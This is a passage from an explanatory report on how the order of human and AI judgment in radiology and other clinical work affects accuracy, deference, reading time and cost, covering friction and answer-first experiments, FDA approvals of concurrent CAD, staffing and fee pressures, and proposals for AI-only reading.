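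An experiment with a language model suggests that a rule applied to some cases can change how people behave in others. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions in four subjects. Participants could press a button to see the model's answer. In one group, people who had outscored the model on a short quiz in a subject then had to click a second time, after a message comparing the two scores. The researchers call this selective friction because it makes the AI slightly harder to reach in only some cases.

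Of the 53 people in the friction group, 49 faced the extra click in mathematics and none did in biology. Yet the group looked at the model's answers significantly less often in all four subjects, including biology. The group's accuracy didn't change significantly. Collins and colleagues suggest that reading about the model's weakness in one subject led people to doubt it in others, and the group's estimates of the model's accuracy did fall in every subject. The message about the weakness may therefore have reduced use of the model more than the extra click did.

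This experiment doesn't show that an extra click makes people form their own answer first, because nobody had to record one before seeing the model's. Some participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. Clicking takes less effort than recording an answer, but it leaves no evidence of what the person thought.

### Using time that passes anyway

In emergency care, information about a patient arrives piece by piece, so people can form a judgment while they are still listening. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 clinicians, including surgeons and physicians. A recording described each of 12 injured children for about 90 seconds. Participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In six cases, an AI recommendation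 appeared when the recording ended. In the other six, participants had either no AI or only a running summary of the child's condition.

The recommendations didn't measurably lengthen decisions, though the 30-second limit left little room for a delay. With the recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7), but the recommendations alone may not explain this gain. Participants who got them also had the summary, and accuracy was not significantly different with the summary alone. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations.

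In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When they saw it, they usually kept their first answer. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong first answers after seeing a correct recommendation, and abandoned 2 of 31 right ones after seeing an incorrect one. Across all cases, with and without recommendations, they changed 11% of their answers at some point.

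This design gets a first answer with almost no extra effort, but the advice can arrive too late to be useful. Penda had the same problem when it tried running AI Consult only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable reversing it. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that earlier advice would have more influence but would rest on less information. They also let participants wait for the recommendation before answering.

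Radiology has natural waits too. Alerts for pulmonary embolism nearly always arrive after the radiologist has opened the scan, and a service could ask for a quick answer before the alert arrives. A deliberate delay, like the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, adds waiting time instead of using time that already exists.

### Changing the order to suit the person or the case

A service could require first answers only from people who tend to follow wrong advice, and only on difficult cases. Swaroop and colleagues explored this with the volunteers who solved alien puzzles under time pressure and got a random mixture of AI advice before their first answer, AI advice after it, and no AI. They split these volunteers into two groups by how often they followed bad advice.

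On hard puzzles, the first group scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice from the start. On easy puzzles, they did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice from the start. The second group gained little accuracy from answering first, even on hard puzzles. If this pattern held at work, a service could drop the answer-first rule for most people on most cases.

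There is little evidence for it. The published averages imply that the jump from 55% to 70% came from only about two dozen people, who each solved roughly four hard puzzles in each order. Nobody then tested a rule based on the pattern with new volunteers. Managers would also have to tell some staff that they must answer first because they trust the AI too much.

Difficulty is hard to know in advance, except in a made-up puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues suggest estimating it from how uncertain the AI is, but that would miss cases where the AI is confident but wrong. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among the examinations that the AI had confidently tagged as normal. A rule requiring first answers only when the AI was unsure would have skipped all 20.

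Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice on some cases. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which Noti and Chen showed people advice about the risk of reoffending only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person, and overall performance improved. *When not to help* (2025) mathematically models an AI that gives or withholds advice case by case, but it assumes that the advice is always right. Under that assumption, withholding advice can never improve the decision at hand, so the model can't be used to estimate how well varying the order case by case would catch the AI's mistakes.

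People may rely more on advice that they see only sometimes. In the alien puzzles, this scarcity effect appeared only when there was no clock, perhaps because time pressure had already made people rely on the AI more. It also appeared only when the advice came before people answered. Noti and Chen found it even when people answered first, but their tasks took about 10 seconds, while the alien puzzles took nearly a minute. Swaroop and colleagues think people trust their own answer more after working on it for longer. If so, adaptive and sampled rules carry more risk on quick tasks, and a service should check whether people follow more wrong advice in the cases where they see it immediately.

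### A day of 100 cases

The invented radiologist from the start can show how much time some of these designs would take. The example makes these assumptions:

- The unaided look takes 180 seconds, recording the answer 20, and reading the AI output 20.
- The first answer differs from the AI output in 20 cases out of 100, and each of those needs a second look of 100 seconds.
- With concurrent display, a case takes 180 seconds in all, because the marks shorten the search.
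- Every first answer is real, and it becomes the final answer unless the radiologist changes it.
- Comparing the answer with the AI output takes no time, and sampling some cases doesn't change the speed on the others.

With disagreement-only display, the radiologist reads the AI output in just the 20 cases where it differs, so the average time per case is

180 + 20 + 0.2 × (20 + 100) = 224 seconds

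The table also includes a stricter version, in which the alert appears in only 1 in 100 cases, close to the rate in PRAIM.

| Design | First answers | Minutes per day | Added to concurrent display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent display | 0 | 300 | – |
| 10% sample | 10 | 310 | 10 |
| Disagreement-only, 1 alert | 100 | 335 | 35 |
| Disagreement-only, 20 alerts | 100 | 373 | 73 |
| Full rule | 100 | 400 | 100 |

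The sample adds the least time overall, but each first answer still takes a minute, the same as under the full rule. Disagreement-only display reduces the time per first answer to 44 seconds with 20 alerts and 21 seconds with one alert. The one-alert version takes less time because the radiologist isn't told about most of the disagreements, including some in which the AI is right.

The result depends heavily on how much search time the early marks save. If they saved none, concurrent display would take 220 seconds per case (180 + 20 + 20), or 367 minutes a day. The full rule would add 33 minutes to that, disagreement-only display with 20 alerts would add 7, and the sample would add 3. If disagreement-only display produced a single alert, the radiologist would finish 31 minutes sooner than with concurrent display, because the other 99 cases would have no AI output to read.

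## How cost pressure moves services toward AI-first work

A service short of staff or money can save some time by showing clinicians the AI output earlier, and far more by letting AI handle some cases alone. In 2016, US regulators began to approve software that radiologists could consult from the start of a reading. Some hospital executives now want permission to let AI read normal scans alone. No study appears to have isolated cost as the cause of this shift, but the approvals, staffing figures and fees show who would gain from it.

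### Who gains the time

| Arrangement | What the radiologist does | Who gains the time |
|---|---|---|
| CAD as second reader | Reads the whole scan, then checks the marks | Nobody, because reading takes longer |
| Concurrent display | Reads the whole scan with the marks showing | The radiologist, until the department adds more scans to the list |
| AI draft | Checks and edits a report | A radiologist who earns a fee per report, or a hospital that pays a salary |
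| AI-only reading of some cases | Reads only the scans the AI passes on | The hospital, which pays for fewer readings |

The invented radiologist needs 240 seconds per case in the human-first order and 180 with concurrent display, or 67 and 50 hours for 1,000 cases. If the AI handled 700 of the cases alone and the radiologist read the other 300 at 180 seconds each, the reading would take 15 hours. The remaining cases would probably be harder and take longer. Dropping the first answer therefore saves 17 hours, and letting the AI handle the 700 cases alone saves up to 35 more. A manager who gives up first answers to save money has an even stronger financial reason to let the AI handle cases alone.

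Patients benefit from the time saved if the hospital uses it to shorten its waiting list. When CAD is used as a second reader, the extra minutes help patients only if they lead to a better diagnosis.

### When US labels stopped requiring a first reading

Early U.S. labels for computer-aided detection (CAD) software required radiologists to read the images before seeing the software's marks. The FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, which marks mammograms, in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, it brings suspicious areas to the radiologist's attention only after the initial reading. Fifteen years later, the label of another mammography product still required an initial read before radiologists reviewed its marks, according to Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*.

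The change came on 9 September 2016, when the FDA cleared ClearRead CT, which removes the blood vessels from a chest CT and marks possible lung nodules. Its maker announced that it was the only FDA-cleared device to support concurrent reading, according to Imaging Technology News' *Riverain Technologies Earns FDA Approval ClearRead CT Software* (2016). The clearance documents describe an aid for use "during review", though they don't use the word "concurrent", and report that radiologists read faster and more accurately with it than unaided.

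Two months later, the FDA (2016) approved QVCAD, which marks suspicious areas on breast ultrasound. This time the agency's summary explicitly described concurrent use. Innolitics' *QVCAD SYSTEM* reproduces that summary, which reports a trial with 18 radiologists and 185 cases. Reading took 71 seconds less with the software. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.044 to a rise of 0.016. The product passed because the trial's rules allowed a fall of up to 0.05, so the maker had to show that radiologists were faster but not that they were more accurate.

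The same two tests applied to PowerLook Tomo Detection, the first concurrent CAD for breast tomosynthesis, which the FDA approved in March 2017. In its trial, the source of the 29.2% figure for tomosynthesis, radiologists saved an average of 19.6 seconds, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017). They knew they were being timed and that the software was meant to make them faster, which may have encouraged them to hurry when they used it. The FDA also noted that the analysis treated speed and accuracy separately, so it did not penalize fast readings that were wrong.

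The FDA recognised that radiologists might rely too heavily on the absence of marks and miss a cancer, a real risk because the software couldn't detect calcifications. The agency considered this risk acceptable because the radiologist always makes the final decision. This moved the human safeguard from before the software's output to after it. The agency also counted the shorter reading time as a benefit because a radiologist "is able to review more patient images", and it expected the saved time to go into more scans.

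Time savings grew with the next version of the product. Innolitics' *PowerLook Tomo Detection V2 Software* reports a 52.7% reduction in reading time and a rise in the area under the ROC curve from 0.795 to 0.852. With results like these, a manufacturer has little commercial reason to ask for a label that makes radiologists read the images before seeing the AI output.

The older kind of label didn't disappear at once. In July 2017 the FDA authorised QuantX, a diagnostic tool for breast MRI, as a second reader, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. For CAD that marks suspicious areas, US rules now require the label to describe the intended reading protocol in detail, but they don't prescribe the order, so the maker proposes one and tests the product that way.

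### More scans, fewer radiologists and lower fees

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answers, reports a 32% shortfall of radiologists, or 2,313 full-time consultants, up from 29% a year earlier. It forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, complex imaging grew by an average of 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%. At those rates, each radiologist has about 10% more complex scans to read after five years.

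The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them, so it has an interest in how it defines safe staffing. But NHS data also show the delays, with nearly one million scan results in England taking longer than a month in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

Departments often can't hire the staff they need. In 2025, 38% had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024. Departments spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff, which the college says would have paid for more than 3,000 consultants.

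A human-first rule would add to the shortage. The UK has about 4,900 full-time consultants, judging by the census figures. To use two invented percentages, if they spend half their time reading scans and the rule made reading 10% slower, the country would need about 250 more just to keep up. A department with a hiring freeze would have to make patients wait longer.

In the United States, the pressure comes partly from fees. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sets the fee for each service by multiplying its assigned points by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that this amount will fall for most doctors from about $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the 2.31% cut to the end of a temporary increase, which Congress could still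 replace.

For a scan worth two points, Medicare would pay $66.80 in 2026 and $65.26 in 2027. To keep the same hourly income, the hypothetical radiologist would have to save about 6 seconds on a 240-second case. Switching from the human-first order to concurrent display would save 60 seconds and raise hourly income from $979 to $1,305 at the 2027 rate. The annual cut is therefore a small incentive compared with the one that already exists wherever the fee is the same in either order.

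Medicare has also begun to assume that doctors get faster. In 2026 it introduced an "efficiency adjustment" of −2.5% for most services not paid by time, with further adjustments every three years, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026*. Three cuts of that size would total 7.3%. A practice that kept a human-first rule would get the lower fees without the faster reading that Medicare assumes.

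The effect on radiology was modest in the first year. ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* reports that Medicare estimated a 2% cut for the specialty from the 2026 changes, with professional fees in hospitals down 3% and total fees at imaging centres up 1%.

### A proposal to let AI read first

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a panel discussion on 25 March 2026, he said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulations allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that, under this arrangement, AI would do the first reading and radiologists would check only the images it found abnormal. Katz expected major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn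 hospital with tight finances, called the idea "a game-changer".

David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the panel that the AI used there read mammograms better than people. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that remark to Katz. Lubarsky said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

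That error rate sounds tiny partly because cancer is rare. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer and the AI calls 9,000 mammograms normal. At Lubarsky's rate, about three of those 9,000 women would have cancer, so the AI would miss about 1 in 20 cancers. That might be an excellent result, since radiologists miss cancers too, but a hospital would need to compare it with its own radiologists' miss rate.

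PRAIM, the German screening study, gives a rough check. Radiologists there found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. The true rate must be higher, because that count excludes cancers the radiologists also missed. Under Katz's plan, nobody would have read those examinations, and the hospital would have learned of the 20 cancers only when the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

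Under the plan, radiologists also couldn't give independent first answers on the scans they still read, because they would know that the AI had found something on every one, even with its marks hidden. A hospital could mix in some scans that the AI had called normal, but it would give up part of the saving.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He gave no figures, and the PRAIM results suggest that the harm would depend heavily on the task and on where the hospital set the threshold for "normal".

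Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned how much replacing radiologists with AI would save. In a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiologists account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million, under 8% of the $1.2 billion deficit that the department expects within four years. This counters the claim that AI could rescue a health system's finances. Managers might still try to replace radiologists, though, because saving tens of millions of dollars would appeal to a department in deficit. Brunner also pointed to AI errors, missing infrastructure and opposition from lawyers and legislators.

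### Drift without a change of rules

Radiologists can come to accept the AI's answer more often even if nobody changes the official workflow. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* tracked embolism-detection software across eight sites of a US hospital system that introduced it between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, an orange alert appeared and the scan moved to the top of the list. Radiologists rejected 30% of these detections in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

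Radiologists may have learned from what happened to patients after alerts that the AI was usually right, or they may have got used to accepting alerts and checked them less carefully. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

The diagnosis rate varies too much to separate these explanations. The AI flagged about 11% of scans. If radiologists confirmed 88% of those instead of 70%, and nothing else changed, they would diagnose about 2 more embolisms per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate ranged from 7% to 14% over the whole period, so a rise of that size could easily go unnoticed. Even a clear rise wouldn't show whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

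Among the radiologists who disagreed with alerts most often, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later become more independent. But the typical radiologist read few of these scans. Someone who read ten a month would see about one alert, so a few decisions could make their rate for the year very high or very low.

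Recording the radiologists' first answers, before they saw the AI output, would have given the hospitals much better evidence. If the radiologists had learned to recognise clots they used to overlook, their first answers would agree with the AI more often. If they were deferring to the AI, their first answers would stay the same and they would revise them more often. Those revisions could still be sensible if the AI was right, so the hospitals would also have to check those cases against a reliable diagnosis.

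The study also reports that the mean number of these scans per radiologist per month rose from 5.3 before the AI to 10.4 afterwards. This is weak evidence that AI made radiologists more productive, because monthly scan volumes had been growing for years before the software arrived and the number of radiologists in the data fell from 309 to 187. The researchers name staffing and volume trends as possible causes. The figure is also a poor measure of a radiologist's total workload, since 10.4 scans at a median of 9.1 minutes each take about an hour and a half a month.

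Patients did not get results sooner either. The mean time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours afterwards. The hospitals may have done well to avoid a longer delay as volumes grew, but this could be due to the AI, better staffing or other changes.

### Whether the savings arrive

Hospitals that stop requiring staff to decide before seeing AI output don't always save the time they expect. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) tested this with 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, where a junior radiologist drafts each report and a senior one reviews it. After the hospitals introduced AI for lung nodules, both radiologists could consult its output while they worked. The study measured how long the junior radiologist took to draft each report.

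The analysis compares the change in time for chest CTs, where radiologists had the AI, with the change for other CTs, where they did not. The times below are in minutes, adjusted for the radiologists' sex, rank and experience.

| Hospital and type of scan | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Anzhen, chest | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Beijing Anzhen, other | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
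| Tsinghua Changgung, chest | 6.09 | 7.18 | – |
| Tsinghua Changgung, other | 7.70 | 7.90 | – |

At Anzhen, chest reports took 2.59 minutes (28%) less by the second year, while the time for other reports hardly changed. At Changgung, chest reports took 1.09 minutes longer in the first year and other reports took 0.20 minutes longer. The difference between those two increases, about 0.9 minutes, could be due to chance. Changgung adopted the AI later and has no second-year figures, so chest reports there might have sped up later, as they did at Anzhen.

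Anzhen also had more room to improve. Even in the second year, its chest reports took longer than Changgung's had taken before the AI. The later data include part of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed the reasons for chest scans much more than the reasons for head or abdominal scans. The researchers left out the first months of the pandemic, but some of the time saved at Anzhen could still come from easier chest scans.

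The study's main result, an overall increase of 0.86 minutes, is misleading because the mix of hospitals changed. Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest reports before the AI was introduced and 75% afterwards. Chest reports took longer there, so the average would have risen even if nobody had slowed down. The separate results for each hospital are a better guide for managers.

AI drafts seem to save much more time. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported on 1,054 chest X-rays unaided. At least four weeks later, they reported on the same X-rays with AI that sorted their worklist and proposed findings for the report. They accepted or rejected each finding and could edit the text. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays the AI had classified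 as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

The hospital reports about 145,000 chest X-rays a year. If each took 1.47 minutes less, the median saving, radiologists would save about 3,550 hours a year, roughly the working time of two people. Real savings would probably be smaller, because the radiologists had seen the X-rays before and the AI session always came last. The two sessions also used different systems to record the times.

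The study didn't measure accuracy, which is an important omission when a reading takes 12 seconds. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases but added one that the AI had not flagged in only 3%. The AI may have overlooked very little, or the radiologists may have focused on its findings and searched less for others. Finding out which would require comparing their readings with a reliable diagnosis.

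The Royal College of Radiologists found that 75% of UK departments use AI for some purpose and over half use it to help interpret images. Nearly three-quarters of those using it for interpretation say it has had no effect on their workload so far. The college thinks AI could be more useful for tasks such as drafting reports, where few departments use it yet. If departments follow that advice to save time, they will move from concurrent display to AI-first work.

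### Translators and piece rates

Translation went through a similar change earlier. Many translators now correct a machine's draft, a practice called post-editing, instead of translating from scratch. In a two-day test at the software company Autodesk, published in 2010, Plitt and Masselot timed 12 translators working both ways. Post-editing raised their output by an average of 74%, cutting the time per word by 43%. The gains varied widely among translators, and machine translation has improved greatly since then.

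Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for translation from scratch. If a translator works 74% faster when post-editing, a 43% rate cut leaves hourly earnings unchanged, and the client gets the whole benefit. A translator who works only 30% faster would earn about 25% less per hour at that rate.

A lower rate also makes it unaffordable for translators to work independently first, even if no rule forbids it. Someone who translated a passage before looking at the machine's version would do the full work for the reduced price. Radiologists could face the same problem if insurers set fees on the assumption that an AI has already drafted the report.

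### What pushes back

Fear of lawsuits gives hospitals a reason to keep having radiologists read scans before seeing AI output, because mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AI-only reading is also legally risky, because the hospital would have no radiologist's judgment to point to if the AI missed something. But fear of lawsuits can also make radiologists reluctant to overrule the AI.

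Professional guidance is mixed. Gleeson and colleagues report that radiologists regard second-reader CAD as a "time-thief" because they have to sort through false marks and spots of doubtful importance. They still consider CAD essential for lung cancer screening, where finding as many nodules as possible is critical. They also worry that young radiologists on call will use AI as a first reader without authorisation and will lack the experience to challenge its mistakes. Their guide limits AI to supporting radiologists, who must keep the final decision. This rules out AI-only reading but permits concurrent display.

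The law has a similar gap. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under European regulators' guidance, a token human check is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. None of these rules requires the reviewer to answer before seeing the AI output. Recorded first answers would still help an organisation that had to prove its reviews were genuine.

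Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research want to change the division of work instead. In a 2025 editorial, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes, they argue that radiologists who share a task with AI often don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. They propose three alternatives:

- The AI prepares the background, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
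- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they work together on the rest.

The two arrangements that divide the work within a case could protect the radiologist's independent judgment while adding little time. The radiologist would read the scan without an AI opinion on it, so they would have no marks to check or disagreements to settle. But the patient would lose the chance of an AI noticing something the radiologist had missed.

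Dividing whole cases between AI and radiologists comes close to Katz's plan. In one example, a screening system clears normal results and sends only abnormal ones to a radiologist. The proposal could therefore help managers who want AI to handle cases alone, as well as radiologists who want to work without AI advice. Rajpurkar and Topol say that hospitals should first test each arrangement in real clinics, measure accuracy and patient outcomes as well as efficiency, and publish the results.
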